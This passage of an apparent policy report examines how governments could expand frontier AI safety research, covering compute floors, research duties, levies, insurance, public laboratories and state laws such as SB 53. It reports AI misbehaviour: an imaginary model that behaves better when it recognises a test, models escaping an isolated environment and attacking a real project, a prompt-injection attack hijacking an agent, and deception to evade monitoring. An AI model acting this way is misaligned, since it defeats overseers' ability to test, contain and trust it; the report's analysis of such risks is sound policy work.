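| Full speed, no cut | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
| Fixed shares, customers pay | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Fixed shares, best rule if customers cannot use the freed compute | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |
| Changing shares, customers pay | 50% | over 33%, falling to 5% | the rest | 51.0% |

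In Gan's model, front-loading the safety work removes almost seven more percentage points of risk than a fixed share does, at the same cost to customers. The AI Futures Project would instead start low and raise the requirement later. Gan can start high because the regulator in the model sees exactly how the company uses its compute, and the company has no aims of its own. A real regulator would first have to learn whether companies were doing what they claimed, which is a good reason to begin with a small floor.

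The model's answer on whether research or customers should give up compute also changes easily. If capability research takes more than about 64 per cent of compute, cutting research loses less value than cutting customer services, however much compute customers can use. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on uses other than serving paying customers, which points towards cutting research. But that figure includes free users and the company's internal use. The answer can also change with the rate at which extra services lose value, which Gan treats as a choice rather than an estimate. Since the starting risk is also an assumption, the model is more useful for working out how much would be lost under a floor, and by whom, than for choosing the floor's size.

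It also helps with the objection that safety work can speed up capabilities. Gan tests fixed-share rules against 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten where safety work does not advance capability, a rule fixed in advance is at most 0.28 percentage points worse than one chosen with full knowledge. Where it does advance capability, the fixed rule can be 5.9 points worse, even with the 11.5 per cent budget. A regulator would therefore gain more from learning whether safety work advances capability than from learning whether it is unusually unproductive.

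The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research required by its floor would also advance capabilities, by as much as another 5 per cent of compute spent on capability research. In Gan's formula, cutting capability research from 50 to 5 per cent of compute slows it to about 32 per cent of its previous pace. Including the spillover from safety research raises that to about 45 per cent, which is still much slower than without the rule but about 40 per cent faster than without the spillover.

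### Would foreign rivals overtake?

A country that slows its own companies could lose its lead to others. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American models and use American methods, and would progress more slowly with less to copy. The group also argues that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a hostile state, so China might soon obtain any capabilities they gained by racing ahead. If China came close to taking the lead, the United States could speed up again.

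These are estimates by people who want a slowdown, and the last step depends on officials noticing in time that the lead is disappearing. Chinese companies could also read published research as easily as American ones, which is partly why the group limits its publication rule to safety research. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR staff member who would like companies to publish all their AI research concedes that they would lose enormously valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead.

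The objection applies mostly to rules that take compute from capability research. In Gan's model, taking safety compute from customers does not delay capabilities, though the model leaves out the indirect effect of lower sales, which may lead a company to buy less compute later. A duty to answer particular questions would use less of a company's compute than a 25 per cent floor. If the duty applied to every model sold in a country, foreign companies selling there would also have to meet it.

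### Questions a company must answer

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, has made safety data a condition of sale since 2007, under the principle "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with data on its properties and hazards, and must supply more data as the tonnage rises. Before REACH, the roughly 100,000 chemicals already on sale in 1981 had gone largely untested, and the authorities had selected only 141 of them for full risk assessment under an earlier programme. By REACH's last main deadline in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances. Companies that register the same substance normally have to submit shared data and divide the cost, so that none of them gets the others' research for free.

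The data were worse than the count suggests. The European Chemicals Agency repeatedly found important safety information missing from most of the files it examined in detail, though it picked files that looked weak. Companies often used data on similar substances to avoid new tests, which the law allows if the comparison is sound. The agency originally had to check only 5 per cent of files in each tonnage band, and the EU raised this to 20 per cent in 2020. The law made it much easier to check whether a company had filed something than whether the file contained adequate safety information. An AI law with the same weakness would produce a lot of research done only to meet the filing requirement.

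Since 2007, American law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to order a company to study a serious risk after a drug is approved, set a timetable for the study, and fine the company for delay. Before that, it could usually only request such studies. When the FDA approved febuxostat, a gout drug, in 2009, it required a further trial of the drug's effects on the heart. The trial found more deaths from heart disease among patients taking febuxostat than among those taking an older drug, and in 2019 the FDA restricted febuxostat's use and gave it the strongest type of warning. The required research was important, but patients took the drug for ten years before the warning changed.

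Many other studies ran late. In 2017 Steven Woloshin and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on about 600 studies that the FDA had ordered, or companies had promised, in 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, a little over half were complete and about a fifth had not started. Delay would do more damage in AI, where a company may replace a model within months. A useful order would therefore need deadlines measured in months, and would need to bind the developer even after it withdrew the model.

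A regulator could order Heron's maker to find out how the model behaves when researchers suppress its ability to recognise a test. The company would do the work, and the regulator would check the method and the data. The law would not need to define safety research in general, and companies would have less room to relabel other work as safety research than if they had to do a required minimum amount. However, a company could answer the question too narrowly, and the regulator could miss dangers it had not thought to ask about.

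METR put written questions to frontier developers for a public report on the risk of losing control of AI. Each question had to be obviously relevant to that risk, so METR could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff vetted the answers, and the companies could redact them. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR staff member quotes a friend who compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" METR depended on the companies' cooperation, whereas a regulator with legal powers could ask broader questions, demand the underlying records and follow up. It would still need staff who could tell a poor answer from a good one.

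### A levy that pays outsiders

A levy takes the choice of research away from the company. Britain introduced one for gambling operators in April 2025, at rates from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent of what they keep after paying out winnings. Ministers expected it to raise about £100 million a year. A fifth goes to research through the national funding agency, UK Research and Innovation, and the rest to preventing and treating gambling harm. Previously, operators had to contribute something but could choose the amount, and some gave £1. In 2005 Parliament gave ministers the power to impose a levy, but operators continued to choose how much they gave for almost 20 years.

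The levy is too new to have produced much finished research. So far, it has given researchers a predictable budget and freed them from depending on the industry's goodwill. This independence matters in AI as well, because a company that pays for a study can avoid awkward topics.

Under an AI levy, a tax authority would check revenue and a research funder would choose the projects, so nobody would have to decide whether a company's own work counted as safety research. A 1 per cent levy on a developer with revenue of $20 billion would raise $200 million a year. Companies that sell AI inside other products, such as search engines or office software, could avoid some of the levy by assigning less of their revenue to AI. A charge on chips would be harder to avoid in this way. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that the economist Charles Jones has raised the idea of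 taxing chips to pay for safety research.

A levy, too, might not increase the total amount of safety research. A company that pays $200 million might cut its own safety research, and a government might cut its grants because the levy replaces them. Outsiders also need a company's permission to study its unreleased models, so a levy suits research that does not need the newest model and would work better alongside a duty to give access.

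### Compulsory insurance

An insurer that pays for accidents has its own reason to fund research that prevents them. Trout proposes requiring only the few companies at the frontier to buy insurance, and only for named catastrophic risks. Each policy would provide at least $2 billion in cover and include attacks on infrastructure and biological or nuclear harms, which insurers usually exclude. A regulator would check that each company held a valid policy from a financially strong insurer.

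A company could most easily evade an insurance mandate by insuring itself through a subsidiary, which would put no outside pressure on it, so Trout would forbid this. A loosely written mandate would also let insurers exclude the worst risks or sell policies too small to matter. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured, but the ordinary market would probably fail for cover well above $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage the developers to set up a jointly owned insurer. If they refused, the government would make insurance companies form a pool.

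At a premium of 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $200 million a year. Most of that would have to go into reserves against a disaster, leaving much less for research. A jointly owned insurer should charge less and would have more reason to invest in prevention, since its owners would keep the savings.

The nuclear industry offers some support for charging companies according to how safe they are. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and sets each plant's premium partly by what the inspectors find. By contrast, the fund that pays for oil spills in the United States takes a fixed charge per barrel, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. An AI levy based on revenue would have the same weakness.

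Whether an insurer would pay for research depends on liability law. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it took less care than it should have, and courts tend to judge this by what the rest of the industry does. A single insurer for the whole industry could then hold down claims by keeping standards low, and would have little reason to fund research showing that all developers should take more care. Trout prefers strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were.

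Pricing would also be difficult, because nobody has data on AI catastrophes. Insurers have coped fairly well with dangers they had identified but could not measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents, but badly with dangers they had not considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trout suggests requiring the insurer to search for new threats, which would itself be a modest research mandate. However, even a well-run insurer whose policy is capped at $2 billion would lose no more from a $500 billion disaster than from a $2 billion one.

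## What can publicly funded research add?

When a disaster costs more than a developer and its insurer can pay, the public bears the rest. Governments therefore have a reason to fund research that neither company would. Public money can support this work if officials can identify the right studies and researchers can get the models, compute and staff they need.

### Ways to spend the money

| Method | Models | Compute | Staff |
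|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Mostly released models | Credits, or time on a shared machine | University and non-profit researchers |
| Government laboratory | Unreleased models, by agreement with developers | Its own supply, enough for long tests | Specialists whom developers also want to hire, some with security clearance |
| Shared public compute | Mostly models that anyone can download | A large public machine, or donated time | Engineers to run it; users bring the researchers |
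| Prizes and purchase commitments | Whatever the rules specify | Usually the competitors' own | Judges who can test the results |
| State-run project | Its own frontier models | About as much as a leading developer has | Hundreds of researchers and engineers, many of them from companies |

The public pays for a prize only if somebody succeeds, but judges need a result they can measure. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a two-year contest for software that finds and repairs flaws in other programs. The organisers planted flaws in real programs so that they could count how many each entry found. In the final in August 2025, the seven teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, and the winning team received $4 million.

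In an advance purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product that does not exist yet if it meets a specification. Donors promised $1.5 billion this way in 2009 to bring pneumonia vaccines to poorer countries. A government could offer $100 million for a tool that finds 90 per cent of the hidden behaviours that testers have trained into a set of models. The winning tool might still miss behaviours that nobody planted, such as Heron's tendency to behave better in tests. Grants suit these problems better because a funder can pay for an attempt without knowing what success would look like.

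### What governments spend now

UK AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models and employs over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT, Britain's science and technology ministry. DSIT's (2025) spending plans gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, enough to maintain its existing work. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the increase. If spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the budget to £100 million a year.

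The institute also leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. It started in 2025 with £15 million, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported, and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI gave about a fifth of that. The fund supported about 60 projects in eight countries with grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and some researchers also received compute. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A gap in funding can break up a university team that has just trained people for the work.

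Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million in 2024 for a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme supports research into systems that engineers can prove will stay within limits, the kind of research that Trout doubted even insurers would fund. Researchers would write a mathematical model of a setting, such as a power grid, and a precise list of what must not happen. An AI system would propose actions together with a proof that they would cause nothing on the list, and a simpler program would check the proof. The proof would apply to the model rather than the real grid, so a hazard missing from the model could still cause a blackout.

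American programmes are smaller or less focused on safety. Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in the 2024 financial year. In January 2024, the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, data and models from federal agencies and companies. Its first call for proposals concentrated on safe and trustworthy AI, but the resource serves AI research of all kinds. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on a full version over six years.

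In 2024, Canada promised its AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years. In 2025, the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. It also started a €107 million pilot to support AI in science, but most of that is not safety research. Singapore's safety institute grew out of a university centre that the government funded with S$50 million in 2022. Japan and South Korea opened institutes in 2024. But *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions but weaker in safety technology and evaluation.

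These budgets are small compared with a single company's spending. According to its accounts, Anthropic spent about $61 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026.

| Programme | Amount | Days for Anthropic to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | 0.6 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, five years | C$50 million | 0.6 |
| Safeguarded AI, whole programme | £59 million | 1.3 |
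| UK AISI, one year as planned in 2025 | £60 million | 1.3 |
| UK AISI, increase of October 2026 | £120 million | 2.6 |
| US research resource, full version, six years | $2.6 billion | 43 |

Most of Anthropic's spending is not on safety, but its safety research may have used about $200 million of compute in that quarter, which is about two and a half times what UK AISI had planned to spend in a year. Safety is also a modest part of public support for AI. UKRI, Britain's national research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI in general over four years.

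### What government laboratories have found

UK AISI staff worked with Oxford and other universities on a study of persuasion, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It consisted of four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

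The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points relative to the control group. Randomly chosen members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI lost its advantage over them only when the researchers restricted it to human speed and length. Without that limit, it replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

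Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. Compared with the control group, participants gave 21 pence more after a conversation with an AI and 7 pence more after a conversation with a professional canvasser.

These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points, and neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Participants were also paid for conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would spend that long with a campaign's chatbot unpaid. The study is strong evidence that AI can out-argue skilled people by text, but much weaker evidence that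 it can change an election.

No developer appears to have changed its models because of the study. A company could reduce the risk by making its chatbot give slower, shorter answers, but that would make it less useful for most other purposes. Developers could more easily act on the finding about inaccurate claims, since customers want accurate answers too.

Developers respond faster when a government laboratory finds a specific fault. In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with text that tricked the agent into following an attacker's instructions. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*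 (2025).

OpenAI says UK AISI spent that summer attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse and produced more than a dozen detailed reports. The company says it responded by changing product settings, correcting how it enforced its rules and retraining some of its filters. OpenAI had reason to praise the collaboration, but NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, also credits CAISI's research with security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

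Users can apply other findings immediately, without any action by a developer. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with users 24 per cent less when the users phrased their views as questions instead of statements, according to MLex's *Phrasing of prompts can shift chatbots’ agreement levels, UK testing finds* (2026).

### What governments know and companies do not

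Governments know things about weapons and foreign attackers that they cannot share with AI developers. A developer can ask its model about nuclear materials, but its staff may not know which details in the answer would help a bomb-maker. A government scientist with security clearance can judge the answer and tell the developer only whether it is dangerous. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes UK AISI's work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies. The disadvantage is that outside scientists cannot check a classified result.

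A government laboratory also has no model to sell, so it can investigate questions whose answers could embarrass every developer. For example, it can pay debaters and canvassers for months to test whether chatbots are more persuasive than they are. It can also report that nobody knows how to solve a problem. In November 2026, UK AISI told the British prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

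Governments have commercial interests of another kind. The package that gave UK AISI its extra £120 million also included £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. In the same package, the government announced a £100 million laboratory for detecting biological threats, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits let the laboratory do much more, but the two companies could be providing twice as much in kind as the government provides in cash. A laboratory that depended on such credits might hesitate to publish something its suppliers disliked.

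Publicly funded research can also help people who want to misuse AI. The persuasion team used the prompting method that earlier research had found most effective, and showed how well it worked. The researchers withheld most of their transcripts, partly because someone could train a more persuasive model on conversations labelled by how far they changed a person's mind. A government laboratory, like a company, has to decide which parts of its safety research are too dangerous to publish.

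### Does public money replace private work?

Suppose a government pays for the $10 million study from the earlier example, which the five developers might have funded together. The companies save $10 million, and the public gains little except certainty that the study will happen. If the study instead costs $25 million, too much for the developers even as a group, public money doesn't replace any private spending. A funder should therefore prefer research that companies wouldn't fund themselves. But it has to judge this from outside, and a company that hopes for free results has a reason to say it wouldn't have done the work.

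Evidence from other fields is fairly encouraging. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending attracts about £2 of private research spending on average. The economists Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied rich countries, using changes in defence spending to separate cause from effect. They found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led to 5 or 6 per cent more private research. Neither estimate is about AI safety, where a company can often use a published result without doing further research of its own.

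Scarce staff are a more serious problem. If few people can do a kind of research, extra money mostly raises their pay or moves them between employers. The economist Austan Goolsbee estimated in 1998 that, because research subsidies raise wages, conventional estimates of their effect could be 30 to 50 per cent too high. UK AISI, for example, has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such moves add no researchers, though they may still be worthwhile if the people hired now publish work that a company would have kept secret.

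Grants can enlarge the safety research workforce by bringing in people from other fields. The Alignment Project is open to disciplines from computer science to cognitive science, and UK AISI's alignment researchers can advise newcomers. A mathematician who switches to safety research adds more to the workforce than an expert who moves from one safety team to another.

It is hard to tell whether a company's contribution to a public fund adds to its own safety spending or replaces some of it. OpenAI described its £5.6 million for the Alignment Project as a complement to its own alignment research, but outsiders cannot verify this because they do not know what OpenAI would otherwise have spent. A funder could ask donors to publish their internal safety spending before and after a donation.

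### Useful research without frontier access

Much valuable research needs only models that anyone can use. The persuasion study used commercial models from four developers. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (February 2026), Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested whether newly released models would argue for things like radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always refused, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, without any trick to get around its safeguards. A non-profit and its academic partners made this comparison, and a customer or regulator could use it straight away.

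Researchers can study a model's internal workings if they can download its weights, and theorists may not need a model at all. Public laboratories can also supply tools so that small university teams don't have to build their own. UK AISI publishes Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and in June 2026 it began releasing other parts of its testing system.

Outside researchers are at the greatest disadvantage when a question depends on how a developer trained a model or uses it internally. A university could look for Heron's problem in an older model that anyone can download, and might learn how a model comes to recognise a test. But it could not determine whether a particular stage of Heron's training caused the behaviour, or whether Heron acts differently when writing code inside the company. Shared compute does not solve this, because researchers cannot run Heron without its weights.

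Academic research is also slow compared with AI development. The persuasion experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026, and some of the models tested were already old by the end. A ranking of models can be out of date before a journal publishes it, though a finding about how persuasion works can still hold after the models are replaced.

### A Manhattan Project for safety

Some people want the state to build frontier models itself, so that its researchers can study them without anyone's permission. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposes an American project with five functions. It would bring the leading developers together to share their plans in confidence, build secure government data centres with no connection to outside networks, and compel the companies to cooperate on safety research. It would also let outside scientists study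 the inside of large models, and train models for the government's own use.

Under this plan, low-risk work would continue as before. A company that wanted to build a somewhat more powerful model would have to disclose its plans and accept testing and audits. Companies could carry out the riskiest training only in the government's data centres. Researchers there could train models with no commercial value, including models made to deceive or seek power, to learn how such behaviour develops. They could also build models larger than any company could yet afford, to discover dangers years before models of that size reached the market.

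That last idea has become much more expensive. In 2023 the foundation put the cost of training GPT-4, then the leading model, at no more than $200 million, so the several billion dollars it suggested would have bought a large lead over the companies. It gave the cost of the original Manhattan Project as $24 billion in today's money. At its rate in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone would spend about $22 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. A government could still afford to train small models that deceive, but building models years ahead of the companies would now require far more money or taking over their compute.

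*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the US government might legally obtain the compute. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the supply of some materials and services and compel companies to accept certain contracts. The government might use these powers to occupy so much computing capacity that nobody else could train a frontier model, without formally nationalising any company. Lawyers dispute whether the act would allow this in practice.

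Critics object that such a project would speed up the capabilities it was meant to make safe. Staff would learn how to build a more powerful model and could take that knowledge back to their old employers, or a spy could steal the weights. The foundation accepts that its project might produce a dangerous superintelligence, but would rather find out under controlled conditions. Its argument depends on how well those controls work. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a supposedly isolated environment, and another developer's model attacked a real software project during a government test, as UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) recounts. A data centre with no physical connection to the internet should contain a model much better than either set-up did, but it would not stop the model from persuading or deceiving its staff.

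A later government could also change the project's purpose. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race towards artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. A safety project would already have the data centres, staff and models for such a race.

The other main objection is that a state-run project would concentrate power. Whoever controlled it could hold the most capable models and decide whether anyone else could build them. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, but proposes ways to make one less dangerous. Congress would create a board of technical experts that could veto the training of new models. Both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. These checks would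 help more against carelessness and overconfidence than against a president who wanted to misuse the models, because the executive would control the buildings and the security forces that guarded them.

One advantage of government control is security, which companies would find difficult to reproduce alone. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research by RAND, an American policy institute, which found that companies may be unable to protect model weights from determined states without government help. But governments could provide that help to private data centres without running the AI research themselves. IFP's proposal for shared security guidelines is one way to do this.

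### A joint international laboratory

Several countries could jointly own a laboratory so that none controlled it alone. Supporters often compare the idea to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, suggests one version, a large publicly backed project that would do only safety research, with access to developers' models and plenty of compute. The paper warns that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can influence how models are built, and that developers might refuse access for security reasons.

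Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further in the same year. They proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else. This would end the race between companies, but only if every country capable of building frontier models joined or obeyed the ban. A single laboratory would also have no rival to notice its mistakes, and the country that hosted its computers could seize them in a crisis.

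The comparison with CERN is weaker for a laboratory that builds frontier models. CERN's member states can share almost everything they learn about particles because the results have little immediate military or commercial value. Members of an AI laboratory would learn how to train powerful models and could use the methods in their own programs, so a project intended to prevent a race could help more countries join one. A laboratory that developed tests, monitoring methods and security tools would carry less of this risk, but it would still need developers' permission to try them on current models.

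Governments have so far chosen looser cooperation. UK AISI made research agreements with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and with Germany in June. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published in November, the Prime Minister's Office offered the institute's expertise to other countries and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Countries without a capable laboratory could get competent testing much sooner this way than by building their own, but Britain would decide how much of its institute's limited staff time they received.

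## What do the rules now in force require companies to find out and report?

Government laboratories can study an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, so public oversight depends heavily on what the law requires developers to find out themselves and whom they must tell. No rule in force in December 2026 sets how much safety research a company must do. The European Union comes closest, because it requires companies to evaluate their most capable models with up-to-date methods. California requires them to write, publish and follow a safety plan, and New York and Illinois will soon do much the same. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary arrangements.

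| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Who is covered | What they must assess | Who is told, and by when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Catastrophic risk, by the company's own method | Public, at release; state, every three months on internal use and within 15 days of an incident | $1 million per violation |
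| New York, RAISE Act | **Not yet in effect:** starts 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
| Illinois, SB 315 | **Not yet in effect:** starts 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit of compliance | As in New York; public also sees a redacted audit report | As in New York |
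| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the AI Office | Systemic risk, by state-of-the-art evaluation | AI Office; incidents within 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US executive order, June 2026 | In effect, voluntary | Models with advanced cyber capabilities | Nothing; the government does the testing | Federal agencies, up to 30 days before trusted partners | None |
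| White House accord, September 2026 | In effect, voluntary; first deadlines 31 December | Six signatories | Capabilities and alignment | An auditor and a board committee | None |

### California's duty to follow a plan

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Every developer of such a model has some duties, but the main ones fall on large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

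A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, how it protects the weights, and how it manages the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use. The law exempts these internal-use summaries from public-records requests.

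Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly here as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

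The company chooses the tests. Suppose the maker of Heron, the imaginary model that behaves better when it recognises a test, is large enough that all the duties apply. If the company promised in its framework to check whether test results are reliable, it has to investigate Heron's behaviour, and the state attorney general can sue if it does not. Without that promise, it probably doesn't have to investigate. It still couldn't announce that the tests had shown Heron to be safe while knowing that they had not, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

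Holding companies to their own commitments gives them a reason to promise little. A company that commits to ten difficult studies and completes nine breaks the law, even though it has done more than a company that commits to one easy test and completes it. California limits this problem by requiring companies to publish any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, with a justification. Outsiders can then see when a company drops a commitment, but nobody has to approve the change.

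The fine is also small for companies of this size. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on compute about every 24 minutes. A lawsuit by the attorney general would also bring bad publicity, which may worry a company more than the fine, especially if it is about to sell shares.

SB 53 also helps the state learn about problems from the companies' own employees. Developers may not punish employees for reporting a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who found a problem while doing other work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower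 law.

One part of SB 53 could produce research directly. It creates a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for safe and beneficial AI, by 1 January 2027. The provision takes effect only if the state budgets money for it.

### What counts as an incident

California requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve harm: a catastrophe as the law defines it, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and theft of or tampering with model weights that injures or kills someone. Under that last definition, a developer would not have to report the theft of its weights, even by a foreign government, unless the theft led to injury or death.

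The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It requires no injury, and it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

OpenAI's July break-in shows how hard this definition is to apply. The models injured nobody, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind could fit. The models escaped an environment meant to hold them, but it is debatable whether that amounts to deceiving OpenAI and whether a cybersecurity evaluation was "designed to elicit" an escape. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the company had no duty to report, though OpenAI published an account anyway. The three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed seem even less likely to qualify.

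Other laws may still apply. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in under California's law on unauthorised computer access. Only the attorney general, not victims, can sue for SB 53's penalties.

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident, so a company that never looks for incidents never triggers it. Anthropic found its three cases only because it searched its old test records after OpenAI's disclosure. SB 53 does not explicitly require such a search. Requiring large developers to search these records every month would cost them little, since their own models could do most of the reading, and would probably reveal more incidents than a shorter reporting deadline.

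### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions and duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging the internal investigation. Both states allow only 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

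New York's more important addition is a permanent regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's financial regulator with power to make rules. Large developers must register with the office every two years and pay its costs, and it will publish a list of those registered. Without new legislation, it can consider requiring reports beyond those the statute lists, for example on what a company learned after an incident, but its powers cover reporting and publication, not research. Legislators removed an earlier version's whistleblower protections from the final text.

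Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law requires large developers to register and to report incidents within 72 hours starting in January 2027, and to have a published framework and an auditor starting in January 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the developer to hire an outside auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer can require it to read documents on site and forbid it to take notes. The auditor's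 report must describe any material departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls and explain how the auditor reached its conclusions. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The auditor checks whether the company did what its framework promised, and does not have to test a model. If Heron's maker followed a weak framework perfectly, the public could read a clean report about a model that nobody understood. The audit would be more useful for catching a company that published an impressive framework and ignored it. State officials may learn less than the auditor, because the law entitles them only to the redacted report.

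California and New York both came close to requiring outside evaluation. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, California legislators added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passing the bill. An early version of New York's law also included it, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition. Both states now require developers only to disclose how much they used outside evaluators.

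The state laws may not last in their present form. A federal order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Congress is considering bills for a national replacement but has not passed one.

### One year of SB 53

The public record of SB 53's first year is thin, partly because the law keeps incident reports and internal-use summaries confidential. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of incidents, and the attorney general must produce one of employees' reports. Both summaries will combine cases and omit names. Because so few companies are involved, officials may also have to remove most of the useful detail to keep readers from guessing which company a case came from.

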